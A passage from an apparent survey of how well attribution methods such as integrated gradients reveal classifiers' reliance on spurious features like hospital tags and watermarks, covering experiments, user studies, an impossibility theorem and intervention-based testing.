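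However, the reply defends the attribution values more than the images made from them, because software and papers often display absolute values, which discard the signs, the part that changed. A signed correlation of zero also shows only that the attributions depend on the weights, which is necessary but far from sufficient for them to be correct. Researchers still use the test; for example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of a new image model and measured the absolute rank correlation, the version on which integrated gradients had looked insensitive.

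### A watermark that means nothing

If multiplication by the input makes bright structures stand out, a map might highlight a planted watermark even if the network had no reason to use it as a clue. Finding the watermark on a biased network would then prove little. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with pictures of cats and dogs and a translucent, light watermark. They trained three groups of convolutional networks:

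- In the *confounded* group, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the *balanced* group, half of each had it.
- In the last group, no training image had it.

The confounded networks learned a shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same bias and 0.79 on balanced images, while the balanced networks scored about 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then computed maps for every test image with and without the watermark, and divided the average absolute attribution per pixel in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. This ratio was around 1 without the watermark and around 2 with it in all three groups. The networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the most attribution. For integrated gradients on the confounded and balanced networks, the presence of the watermark explained 70% of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had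 predicted the label in training explained 2%.

Another experiment inverted the colour encoding, so that 0 stood for the brightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about as well, but in the confounded and balanced groups integrated gradients now gave the watermark area less relative attribution when the watermark was present. This is probably because integrated gradients multiplies each attribution by the input's difference from the baseline. A baseline of zeros is black in the usual encoding but white in the inverted one, so a light watermark differs from it much less after the inversion. Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions follow the conspicuousness of image structures much more than what the network has learned. For integrated gradients, at least part of this effect comes from the baseline, and they tested only default settings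 and one type of network.

The 2% should also be interpreted with some care. The watermark was an imperfect clue, so a confounded network still used the animals, and its attribution shouldn't all move to the watermark. Clark and colleagues point out that a balanced network may need to detect the watermark to subtract it from the picture underneath. Attribution to the watermark could then accurately reflect what the network computes, even though the network isn't using the watermark as a shortcut. Comparing a network's scores for each image with and without the watermark would show how much the network relied on it.

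But a developer who sees a watermark highlighted on one map still can't tell whether the network uses it to predict the label, subtracts it, or had none in its training data. DeGrave and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping the markers on their radiographs and measuring the change in output.

### Why the studies rank the methods differently

Integrated gradients came first (narrowly) in the background test, third of four on BERT, and nearly failed to distinguish a shortcut from noise in the watermark test. These results don't contradict each other, because the studies measured different things. Take an image of 100 pixels with a planted tag of four, and two invented maps:

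| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Tag pixels | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 0, 0 |
| Other pixels | 48 at +0.5 and 48 at −0.5 | two at 3, the rest at 0 |
| Precision@4 | 100% | 50% |
| Tag's share of absolute attribution | 29% | 77% |
| Tag's share of signed attribution | 100% | 77% |

Bastings and colleagues' measure would rank map A higher, while Zhou and colleagues' would rank map B higher. Schaaf and colleagues found this kind of disagreement in practice. Grad-CAM, which draws coarse heatmaps from a late layer of the network, often had the highest share of attribution inside the animals and the ball, but the poorest agreement between its highest-ranked pixels and those regions.

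Scores also depend on which answer a study counts as correct. In the background test, a method loses points for crediting the animal, even though the network may have used it, whereas in Zhou and colleagues' test, crediting the bird is a mistake by design. Settings can also matter more than the choice of method. On the same BERT network, integrated gradients scored from 0.10 to 0.71 on ordered pairs, depending on the baseline and on whether it explained the logit or the probability.

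The planted feature may favour some methods. For example, a light watermark is easy to find with a black baseline. Clark and colleagues argue that benchmarks built on such conspicuous features make attribution methods look better than they are. They would prefer planted features that blend into the image.

A ranking from one study is therefore a poor guide to another network. Zhou and colleagues instead recommend a dry run before analysing the real model, in which the developer trains a model that is certain to use a known feature and checks that the planned method highlights it. Given the watermark results, it would be sensible to also train a second model on data where the same feature appears at random, using the same baseline and settings for both. If the maps for both models highlight the feature equally, the method can't identify this shortcut.

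## Can attributions reveal a spurious feature that nobody suspects?

A dry run works only if the developer knows which feature to plant. In their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues asked whether attribution maps would reveal a spurious feature that the developer doesn't suspect. Their example is an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag.

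### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The experiments used hand radiographs sorted into five age groups, knee radiographs sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, the experimenters added a spurious feature to the training images of one class. The feature was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand dataset, for example, they added it to the radiographs of children who had not reached puberty.

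The researchers computed a *spurious score* to check that a network relied on the feature. They took images without the feature that the network assigned to some other class, added the feature, and measured how often the prediction switched to the marked class. If a network assigns 400 untagged radiographs to other age groups and adding the tag switches 360 of those predictions to "pre-puberty", its score is 0.9. The researchers call a network "spurious" if its score is above 0.85, and "normal" if its score is below 0.1 for all three features and every class.

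Because this score measures reliance by intervention, the ground truth is more reliable than in most tests with planted features. But the two cut-offs restrict the study to clear cases. The Waterbirds network described earlier still recognised 46% of waterbirds over land, so it would probably have fallen between the cut-offs, and its shortcut might have been harder to see on an attribution map.

Adebayo and colleagues computed integrated gradients with a black baseline and compared maps by SSIM. They interpret values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For the tag, they compared the maps in four ways:

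| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network on tagged images, against a mask of the tag (known feature) | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal network on tagged images, against the same mask (false alarm) | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Spurious and normal networks, both on tagged images | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| Spurious and normal networks, both on untagged images (unknown feature) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

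The mask puts all the attribution on the tag. Judged by the first row alone, integrated gradients finds the tag fairly well in the hand and dog images, and less well in the knee images.

It did much worse on the blurred background, with 0.19, 0.17 and 0.31 for a known feature. Part of the reason may be the black baseline, since the background of a radiograph is mostly black whether it is blurred or not. (An appendix table has 0.49 instead of 0.19 for what looks like the same measure on the hands, so the size of this failure is uncertain.)

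### False alarms

The second row of the table is for a normal network, which almost never changes its prediction to the marked class because of the tag, so its maps should not resemble the mask. Compared with the first row, the similarity falls from 0.67 to 0.46 on hands, but only from 0.47 to 0.41 on knees. On dogs it goes from 0.79 to 0.77, a difference smaller than the measurement error, so you can't tell from the similarity to the mask which network uses the tag.

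The third and fourth rows show a similar pattern. In all three datasets, the spurious and normal networks' maps were more alike on tagged images than on untagged ones, even though the networks behave most differently on tagged images. This is probably because integrated gradients multiplies by the input, which makes the tag stand out on both maps, as in the watermark experiment of Clark and colleagues.

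Some of these false alarms may be partly justified. A spurious score below 0.1 means that the tag rarely changes the predicted class, but the tag could still raise the class's score a little, and some attribution to it would then be correct. This can't easily explain the result for dogs, where the normal network's maps matched the mask about as well as those of a network whose predictions depended almost entirely on the tag.

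Guided backpropagation had the highest similarity to the mask for a known tag (0.76 to 0.88), but it also had the highest similarity score for false alarms (0.61 to 0.81). A study that measured only the known-tag score would have ranked it the best method for finding the tag.

### When the image has no tag

The fourth row simulates an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and inspects only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if the spurious network's maps look like a normal network's, nothing will alert her. They conclude that the methods they tested do not reveal an unknown spurious feature.

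The numbers for integrated gradients don't support this reasoning. Its similarity scores were 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak on the paper's own scale, so the two networks' maps differed considerably. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored about the same. Only the scores for guided backpropagation, 0.64 to 0.75, support the argument as stated.

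The scale may also be wrong for this purpose. Adebayo and colleagues justify it by noting that two random images have an SSIM near zero, but two maps of the same radiograph share the outline of the hand. With a black baseline, both maps are also exactly zero wherever the radiograph is black, which raises their SSIM.

A better reference would be the similarity between two *normal* networks trained with different random seeds. If that were also 0.35, the shortcut would have no visible effect on the maps of untagged images, whereas 0.8 would mean the shortcut had changed them a lot. The experimenters trained five networks for each condition, so they could have computed this similarity, but the paper doesn't report it.

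The conclusion may still be right, for reasons that don't depend on SSIM. The engineer has one network and no normal counterpart to compare it with. Even if she had one, the difference between their attribution maps would not lead her to the tag. An untagged radiograph is usually black where the tag would be, so those pixels get no attribution in any network. At most she might notice odd attributions on the bones.

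But an engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may still see tagged images. If every pre-puberty radiograph in her dataset has a tag, she will see one as soon as she looks at that class. DeGrave and colleagues' maps showed the letters on chest radiographs because the letters were in the images. The fourth row therefore covers a harder case, in which she doesn't suspect the feature and none of the images she inspects contain it. When the images do contain the tag, diagnosis depends on whether the person who sees it highlighted understands what it means.

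### What people concluded from the maps

Two studies with human participants bear on this. As part of the 2020 work with sky and bamboo backgrounds, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to play quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, together with a network's predictions and its attribution maps. They then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

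| Maps shown | Normal network | Network with a spurious background |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

With integrated gradients, the median rating was the same for both networks. Yet for every method, most participants said the spurious network's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Many participants therefore noticed something wrong but still didn't reject the network.

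Their stated reasons help explain this. Participants clearly rejected networks with other faults, such as wrongly labeled training images (a median of 1 with integrated gradients) or a top layer reset to random weights, but mainly because the predictions were wrong and rarely because of the maps. A network with a shortcut usually predicts correctly on images like those it was trained on, so participants don't have the clue they relied on most.

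The rating is also an imperfect measure of detection. A tester might see that a network relies on the background and still recommend it because its answers are right. The task was recognising dogs, so the participants could judge the predictions themselves. Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would still rely on predictions in a field they don't know.

The 2022 study tested 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group that the networks might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. They did not show any integrated gradients maps. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, a ranking of influential training images, or the results of TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept the user has defined with example images. A control group saw only predictions. The median ratings, on the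 same five-point scale, were:

| Shown | Normal, not warned | Spurious, not warned | Normal, warned | Spurious, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group rejected the spurious networks, and it did so only with a warning. This result supports the paper's conclusion better than the SSIM values do.

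The explanations did seem to make people more doubtful of the spurious networks, but not enough to reject them. People who saw SmoothGrad maps or TCAV results without a warning rated these networks one point below the normal ones, whereas people who saw only predictions rated the two equally. But a one-point difference may be noise, since the warned control group rated the spurious networks one point higher than the normal ones.

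The human evidence on integrated gradients comes from the 2020 study of 54 people. The 2022 result may well apply to integrated gradients too, but nobody in that study saw maps made with the method.

Adebayo and colleagues recommend that a developer who suspects a model of relying on a visible spurious feature compute attributions on images that contain the feature, for the class it is thought to predict. This is sensible, but it doesn't help with a feature that nobody suspects. Several later methods try to replace the person who inspects attribution maps one at a time.

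### Searching a dataset for shortcut words

A word that influences a classifier's decisions on one kind of text but not on another is a natural suspect. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, turn this idea into an automatic search:

1. Compute an importance for every word in every text, and average it over the dataset.
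2. Run the same model on a second dataset for the same task, such as restaurant reviews instead of film reviews, and subtract the word's importance there.
3. Replace the remaining words with synonyms, and keep those whose replacement changes the model's accuracy the most.

Rare words can have a high average by accident, so the search lowers their importance. If $I_t$ is the normalised average for word $t$ and $c_t$ is the number of times it occurs, the adjusted importance is

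$$\hat{I}_t = \log I_t - \frac{\lambda}{\log(1 + c_t)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The search then rescales these values to run from 0 to 1 within each dataset.

Suppose "good" has an importance of 0.95 for film reviews and 0.90 for restaurant reviews, while "Spielberg" has 0.90 and 0.20. The differences are 0.05 and 0.70, so only "Spielberg" is flagged as possibly spurious. The comparison would also flag "ambitious", which is a legitimate sign of a good film but rare in restaurant reviews. The synonym check is meant to rule out such words, because replacing a core feature with a word of the same meaning should leave the prediction unchanged. In a review of a bread box, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive, which suggests that "bread" is a spurious feature.

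To evaluate the search, Wang and colleagues showed each suspect to three paid annotators with example sentences and asked whether the word determined the sentiment. If not, it counted as a shortcut. The proportion of shortcuts among the top 50 words rose as the search went on:

| Dataset | Importance only | After the second dataset | After the synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
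| Restaurant reviews | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Kitchen product reviews | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The main results use attention scores, which measure how strongly a BERT model draws on each word when it forms its summary of the text. With integrated gradients instead, the final proportions were 0.34 for films and 0.60 for restaurants. In the top ten, attention did slightly better on both datasets. The attribution method therefore mattered much less than the two later steps. Without those steps, almost none of the top words in film reviews were shortcuts.

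The annotators judged whether a word *should* matter, not whether the model relied on it. "Pyrex" doesn't express an opinion, so it counts as a shortcut if it appears on the list. Only replacing words with synonyms tests whether the model relies on them, and the replacements aren't always equivalent. One published example replaces "iPhone" with "ipod".

A case where the spurious feature was already known is more convincing. A dataset of biographies of surgeons and other physicians had been altered so that few of the surgeons were women and few of the other physicians were men, which encouraged models to rely on gendered words. The search was not given the list of twelve such words, which included "she", "his" and "ms.", but it ranked six of them in its top ten and nine in its top 50.

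The developer therefore doesn't have to suspect any particular word, but she needs a second dataset for the same task, a source of synonyms, and someone to check the results. The second dataset must lack the shortcut. If reviewers on both websites mention a brand mainly when they complain, the brand's importance is high in both datasets and the subtraction removes it from the list.

### Comparing three models

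When images are aligned, the same region can be compared across many of them, much as a word can be compared across texts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, December 2025) uses this in a method called OSCAR. The method compares the model under test with two others. One is a reference model for the same task, trained on data in which an attribute such as sex is balanced across the labels. The other is trained to predict the attribute itself.

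For each model and each test image, OSCAR divides the attribution map into regions and ranks the regions by average attribution. Each region's median rank over all images then determines its place in a single ranking for that model. If the tested model relies on signs of a patient's sex, its ranking should resemble the ranking from the model that predicts sex.

Some resemblance is to be expected anyway, because all three models may favour the centre of the image. OSCAR therefore uses a *partial correlation*, which removes whatever the reference model's ranking can explain. With $T$ for the tested model, $A$ for the attribute model and $B$ for the balanced reference, it can be written as

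$$\rho_{TA \cdot B} = \frac{\rho_{TA} - \rho_{TB}\,\rho_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{TB}^2)(1 - \rho_{AB}^2)}}.$$

Suppose the tested model and the attribute model each have a correlation of 0.6 with the reference. If their correlation with each other is 0.36, the reference accounts for all of it, and the partial correlation is zero. If their correlation with each other is 0.8, the partial correlation is about 0.69, and both models rely on certain regions more than the task explains.

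Achara and colleagues tested this on hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, on fluid around the lungs and sex in chest radiographs, and on Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. For the faces and the radiographs, they trained the biased models on 10,000 images, of which only 50 contradicted the correlation. The partial correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for radiographs and 0.89 for brain scans.

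High partial correlations alone would prove little, so they also trained models on data with more exceptions to the shortcut. As the exceptions increased to 40% of the training images, the models' accuracy on the worst-off group rose, while the partial correlation fell towards zero for radiographs and became negative for faces. The partial correlation therefore follows the strength of the shortcut.

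A more common test is to train a simple classifier to predict the attribute from a network's internal features. For one type of network trained on faces, this classifier reached an AUC of 0.982 on the most biased version and 0.972 on the balanced one. Both networks contained information about gender but used it to different extents. OSCAR detected this difference, which the classifier test could not.

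OSCAR also scores each region by its contribution to the partial correlation. For the most biased face models, the highest scores were around the lower part of the face. For one type of network trained on radiographs, they covered much of the image, perhaps because breast tissue casts a wide shadow. Achara and colleagues also use these scores to weaken the shortcut in a trained model. Nobody has to recognise anything on a map, which is useful because radiologists generally can't tell which features of a brain scan reveal a patient's sex.

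The experiments used Grad-CAM and some versions of LRP, and did not test whether OSCAR works as well with integrated gradients. OSCAR's p-values are also probably too small, because they come from shuffling the regions at random, as if each were independent. But the ResNet-50 used here produces a Grad-CAM map with only 49 distinct values, which the software then enlarges to the size of the image. Blocks of 16 by 16 pixels give 196 regions, so many neighbouring regions have nearly the same attribution.

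The developer must also know more beforehand than with the word search. She needs every image labeled with the attribute, enough data to balance it, and images that are roughly aligned. So she has to suspect the attribute, but she doesn't need to know where or how it appears in the image. In the pneumonia example, she could choose the hospital as the attribute, since hospitals record where a scan was taken. If the network relied on the metal token, the scores might highlight the corner of the image even though nobody had thought of the token.

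### Looking for the shortcut in the training images

None of this helps an engineer whose test images lack the tag and who has no attribute in mind. But if a network learned a shortcut, the feature must have been in its training images. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (October 2025), Bacha and George compute attributions for those images instead.

They start with a test image and look for the training images that most influenced its prediction. Let $\theta$ be the network's weights and $L$ its error on an image. The gradient of $L$ with respect to the weights shows how training on that image would change them. If the gradients for two images point in the same direction, a training step on one also reduces the error on the other. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

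$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{train}}),\; \nabla_\theta L(x_{\text{test}})\big).$$

This score is a function of the training image's pixels, and its gradient with respect to them is the attribution map. The map shows which pixels made the training image influential for this test image. To reduce noise, Bacha and George average the map over noisy copies of the training image, as SmoothGrad does.

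They demonstrated the method on a network that distinguishes sheep from cows. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep pictures in the training set. The test images had no square, and the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal the cause. The most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and their maps highlighted the square.

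This is the situation in the fourth row of the 2022 table, and the method succeeds here because it examines images that contain the feature. But this success is a single published example with a conspicuous patch. In a more systematic experiment, Bacha and George trained networks on images of dogs, ships and cars, raising the share of dog images with a patch from 0% to 100% in 17 steps. As the share rose, the networks more often mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the pixels with the strongest attributions on the training maps fell inside the patch. But the test images also had the patch, so an ordinary attribution map might have revealed it too.

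They also tested whether the maps identify influential pixels in general. They kept the 20% of a training image's pixels ranked highest in the map, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network for one step on the result. The error on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% instead, the error rose by 0.083. Across 1,000 pairs of images, the difference was statistically clear when they kept at most 60% of the pixels.

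There is no control like Clark and colleagues' balanced networks, with the same patch scattered over all the classes. The new maps don't multiply by pixel values, so brightness should affect them less than it affects integrated gradients. But without such a control, it's unclear how often they would highlight a harmless patch.

The developer doesn't need to name the shortcut or label any attribute, but she has to recognise the patch when she sees it. She also needs a reason to start looking. In the sheep example, the reason was a wrong prediction, made because the test images lacked the square. In an ordinary held-out set, the sheep would have had the square and the network would have classified them correctly. She also needs the training images, so an engineer who receives only the finished network, like the one in Adebayo and colleagues' example, can't use the method.

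## What does an attribution prove about reliance?

A developer who sees a hospital tag highlighted may conclude that the network would score the scan differently without it. That doesn't follow, even if the attribution is correct. In the earlier model of clouded lungs $c$ and a tag $s$,

$$F(c, s) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - c - 2s),$$

integrated gradients gives the tag 2/3 of the credit at the input (1, 1). But $F(1, 0) = 1$, so deleting the tag leaves the score where it was. Deleting the lungs changes nothing either, because $F(0, 1) = 1$. The score falls to 0 only when both are gone.

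### Credit without reliance

The two features are redundant because either is enough for the maximum score, so removing just one leaves the score unchanged. Both numbers are correct, since integrated gradients divides the total rise in score from the baseline to the input, which is 1 here, among the features, while deletion measures how much a single change would alter the final score.

No method that satisfies completeness can always give each feature its deletion effect, because these effects don't generally add up to the change in output. In the model above, they add up to 0. In the model $cs$, which needs both features, deleting either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the effects add up to 2.

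The attributions don't even determine the deletion effects. Compare $F$ with the linear model $G = (c + 2s)/3$ at the input (1, 1):

| | $F$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions to lungs and tag | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Score | 1 | 1 |
| Score without the lungs | 1 | 2/3 |
| Score without the tag | 1 | 1/3 |
| Score without both | 0 | 0 |

A developer who has only the score and the attributions can't tell which model she has. If she deletes the tag and finds no change, she might conclude that $F$ is safe, which would be a worse mistake. The effect of the tag depends on the patient:

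| Patient | Score of $F$ without the tag | Score of $F$ with the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Clouded lungs | 1 | 1 |
| Clear lungs | 0 | 1 |

The model gives every healthy patient with a tag the maximum score for pneumonia. Adding tags to the scans of healthy patients would reveal this, but deleting tags from the scans of sick patients would not.

Redundancy also makes rankings unstable when developers retrain a network. Suppose the lungs and the tag predict the label equally well in the training data, and two training runs produce equally accurate networks. One relies more on the lungs and the other more on the tag, so no ranking can stay the same across both networks and be faithful to each. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) builds a theorem on this conflict and proposes averaging attributions over an ensemble of models. Averaging gives a more stable ranking for the ensemble, but a hospital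 that uses one network needs to know what that network relies on.

### Same attribution, different behaviour

A single feature is enough to separate an attribution from the effect of a small change. Take

$$f_0(x) = \min(2x, 1), \qquad f_1(x) = x,$$

with baseline 0 and input 1. Both functions rise from 0 to 1, and there is only one feature to credit, so both give $x$ an attribution of 1. If $x$ falls to 0.9, then $f_1$ falls to 0.9 as well, but $f_0$ stays at 1. It doesn't start to fall until $x$ drops below 0.5.

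If $x$ drops to 0, both outputs fall by 1. Reliance therefore depends on the size of the change as well as on the feature. For example, dimming a tag slightly might not affect a network's output, even if that output depends completely on the tag being present.

In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) generalised examples of this kind. They treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test, in which someone uses the attributions for one input to choose between two claims about the model's behaviour near that input. For instance, the null hypothesis might be that changing feature $j$ within some range leaves the output unchanged, and the alternative that it changes the output. The test is any rule, possibly a randomised one, that turns the attributions into a decision.

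They judge a test by two numbers:

- **Sensitivity** is the probability that the test detects the alternative when it is true, for the model on which the test does worst.
- **Specificity** is the probability that it correctly keeps the null hypothesis when that is true, again for the worst model.

Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "the output changes" with probability 0.8 has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.2. Any such guess gives a sum of 1. The theorem states that for attribution methods that are complete and linear, every test satisfies

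$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

so in the worst case no test based on the attributions beats guessing. The preprint, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), names integrated gradients as one of these methods, along with SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to spurious features, but they call a feature spurious if perturbing it leaves the model's output unchanged, which means that the model doesn't rely on it. A hospital tag is spurious in the usual sense because it has nothing to do with the disease, and the worry is that the model does rely on it. For the tag, the theorem implies that an attribution may not reveal whether the model relies on it.

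### Why the bound holds

The theorem requires a model class that can combine a given behaviour near the input with different behaviours further away. Neural networks meet this condition. A ReLU network can represent any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, so it can be flat near the input and steep elsewhere, or the reverse. The theorem also requires the baseline to lie outside the region where the model's behaviour is being tested.

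For integrated gradients, the argument goes as follows:

1. Choose a range of values around the input, such as 0.9 to 1.
2. Construct one model that is flat in this range and another that slopes there.
3. Between the baseline and that range, adjust both models so that their total rise from baseline to input is the same. The functions $f_0$ and $f_1$ are such a pair.
4. If there are other features, add the same function of those features to both models.
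5. By linearity, the attributions of each sum are the sums of the attributions of its parts. The part that depends only on $x$ gives its entire rise to $x$, and the added part is the same in both models. All attributions are therefore equal.

The test receives the same numbers for both models, so it must return "the output changes" with the same probability $p$ for both. The test is therefore correct with probability $p$ for the sloping model and $1 - p$ for the flat one. Sensitivity is then at most $p$ and specificity at most $1 - p$, so their sum is at most 1.

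In step 5, completeness fixes only the total of the attributions. The part that depends only on $x$ adds nothing to the other features' attributions because Sensitivity (b) requires that a feature without any effect get no credit. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves this step for every method that satisfies both axioms.

Attributions at several inputs would distinguish $f_0$ from $f_1$. At $x = 0.9$, for example, the attribution is 1 for $f_0$ and 0.9 for $f_1$. But by completeness, each attribution is just the function's output at 0.9 minus its output at the baseline, so the developer could have got it by running the model at those two inputs. More integration steps wouldn't help, since the argument already uses the exact integral.

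### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that the developer state which change she cares about, apply random changes of that kind to the input, run the model on the results, and check whether the output changes. If 1% of the possible changes affect the output, 230 random draws have about a 90% chance of including at least one of them, because $0.99^{230}$ is about 0.1.

Finding rarer effects takes many more draws. If only 0.01% of the possible changes affect the output, a 90% chance of finding one requires about 23,000 model evaluations, compared with software libraries' default of 50 steps for integrated gradients. That much computation is a good reason to use attributions to decide which questions are worth asking.

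### Are trained networks as bad as the worst case?

One objection is that the theorem considers the worst models in a rich class, whereas nobody uses a network chosen to defeat the test. Training might produce only better-behaved models. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that structure from training might help. Taimeskhanov and Garreau likewise describe the result as showing what goes wrong when the assumptions about the model are too general.

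One way to make "tame" precise is to limit how quickly the slope changes. If a single feature moves from 0 to 1 and the model's second derivative never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, then the attribution from integrated gradients is the average slope, which differs from the slope at the input by at most $M/2$. When $M = 0.2$, an attribution of 1 means the slope at the input is between 0.9 and 1.1, so the attribution is a good guide to the effect of small changes. For $f(x) = 2x - x^2$, the attribution is also 1, but $M$ is 2, so the bound only places the slope at the input between 0 and 2, and the actual slope there is 0.

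Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove a related result for any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and Sensitivity (b). For a smooth model, its attributions equal

$$\nabla f(x_0) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists feature by feature and $x_0$ may be any point, including the input. They bound the remainder by the model's curvature, and it vanishes if the model is linear. They present this as a fault of the axioms, which tie every such method to gradient times input and possibly to its known problems, such as acting like an edge detector. But the same kind of result also supports the reply, because it suggests that attributions are informative about local behaviour when a model is nearly linear.

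The support is limited, for two reasons. First, their bound assumes that if two models' outputs are close everywhere, their attributions are close too, and integrated gradients doesn't have this property. Take $f = \varepsilon \sin((x_1 - x_2)/\varepsilon)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output is always within $\varepsilon$ of zero, but the attributions are 1 and −1 however small $\varepsilon$ is. (The calculation with $M$ above doesn't need the assumption and extends to several features.) Second, the bound weakens as curvature grows, and a ReLU network has kinks where the curvature is infinite. Taimeskhanov and Garreau propose smoothing the kinks, but the closer the smoothed network is to the original, the larger its curvature.

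Real classifiers also tend to level off, as $f_0$ does and as Inception-v3 did in the experiment by Miglani and colleagues. Integrated gradients was designed for such networks. On a network with curvature low enough that the theorem doesn't apply, the plain gradient would have worked nearly as well.

There is some evidence that attributions and reliance often agree in practice. In the experiments of Bastings and colleagues, integrated gradients found the planted words that determined BERT's answers far more often than chance. *GradCFA* (2026) describes a different comparison, on three tabular datasets. Its algorithm searches for changes to an input that would change the prediction, and the experimenters then repeated the search with one feature held fixed. For a model that predicts obesity levels, the most important feature was weight, and with weight fixed the search had a success score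 of only 0.18. On all three datasets, SHAP also ranked the algorithm's top feature first. This is mild support, since it concerns three top-ranked features and didn't involve integrated gradients.

In the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, by contrast, the watermark received about twice the average attribution whether or not it had predicted the label in training. How often attributions mislead therefore seems to depend on the network, the feature and the baseline, and the theorem doesn't determine it.

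### Change the method or change the question?

Other researchers have responded by giving up the axioms. *Prospector Heads* (2024) cites the impossibility theorems as a main motivation for an attribution method that is neither complete (its scores don't have to add up to the prediction) nor linear. The theorems therefore don't apply to it, but showing that its scores are a reliable guide to the model's behaviour still requires separate evidence.

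Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, regard an explanation as a statistic that summarises a complicated function in a few numbers, much as a mean summarises a dataset. A statistic is useful if people know which question it answers. They argue that attributions fail this test, because many methods are supposed to show which features are "important" but give very different answers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

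Integrated gradients arguably has a clearer meaning than Bordt and colleagues allow, since it measures how much each feature contributes to the change in the model's score along a stated path from a stated baseline. Few developers want to know this, though. They want to know whether the model relies on an artifact in the image, which Bordt and colleagues list among the questions that people bring to explanations. Bordt and colleagues contrast attributions with counterfactual explanations, which answer the definite question of what would have to change for the model to give a different prediction.

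A newsletter essay, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, takes a more relaxed view. It accepts criticisms such as the lack of an agreed definition of importance, but mostly as guidance for research, and objects to the "perfectionism" of avoiding every method that has such flaws. That attitude is reasonable if a wrong attribution only wastes a few hours, but not if a hospital would approve or reject a model because of an attribution map.

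### From a map to a test

The practical answer is to treat an attribution as the source of a hypothesis and to test the hypothesis on the model:

1. **State the hypothesis.** Use the maps to name a feature, a class and a direction, such as "a tag in the corner raises the pneumonia score". Decide before testing how large an effect would matter.
2. **Change the feature and keep the input realistic.** Remove the tag from scans that have it and add it to scans that don't, for patients with and without the disease. Record the change in score as well as the change in predicted class.
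3. **Make a control change.** Alter something of similar size and appearance that shouldn't matter, on the same scans.
4. **Break the correlation.** Measure accuracy separately on tagged healthy patients and untagged sick ones.

Step 2 needs both directions because of redundancy, as the table of sick and healthy patients showed. It should also use scans that the developer didn't choose for their striking maps, or the result will exaggerate how common the problem is.

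The control in step 3 estimates how much of the effect comes from editing the input at all. If removing the tag lowers the average pneumonia score by 0.30, and removing an equally large patch elsewhere lowers it by 0.25, most of the fall has nothing to do with the tag. If removing the other patch lowered the score by only 0.02, the fall of 0.30 would be strong evidence that the model relies on the tag. The study by Mudrakarta and colleagues used harmless question prefixes as its control, and the COVID-19 study used random patches. The edited molecules had no such control.

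### When the edit itself is the problem

The simplest way to remove a tag is to paint a black rectangle over it. If the training images had no such rectangles, the network has to extrapolate, and its output may change because of the rectangle, leading the developer to blame the tag wrongly. The rectangle's size and position also still reveal that there was a tag, so a network that relies on the tag might keep the same score, and the developer would miss the reliance. Filling the area with nearby background is usually better, and filling a control patch in the same way shows whether the filling itself has an effect.

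To be realistic, an edited image must be one that a hospital or photographer could plausibly have taken, but its combination of features can be rare in the training data. If nearly every sick patient in that data has a tag, a scan of clouded lungs without a tag is unusual, but the test requires it. A waterbird over land is also realistic, unlike a waterbird with a grey square behind it.

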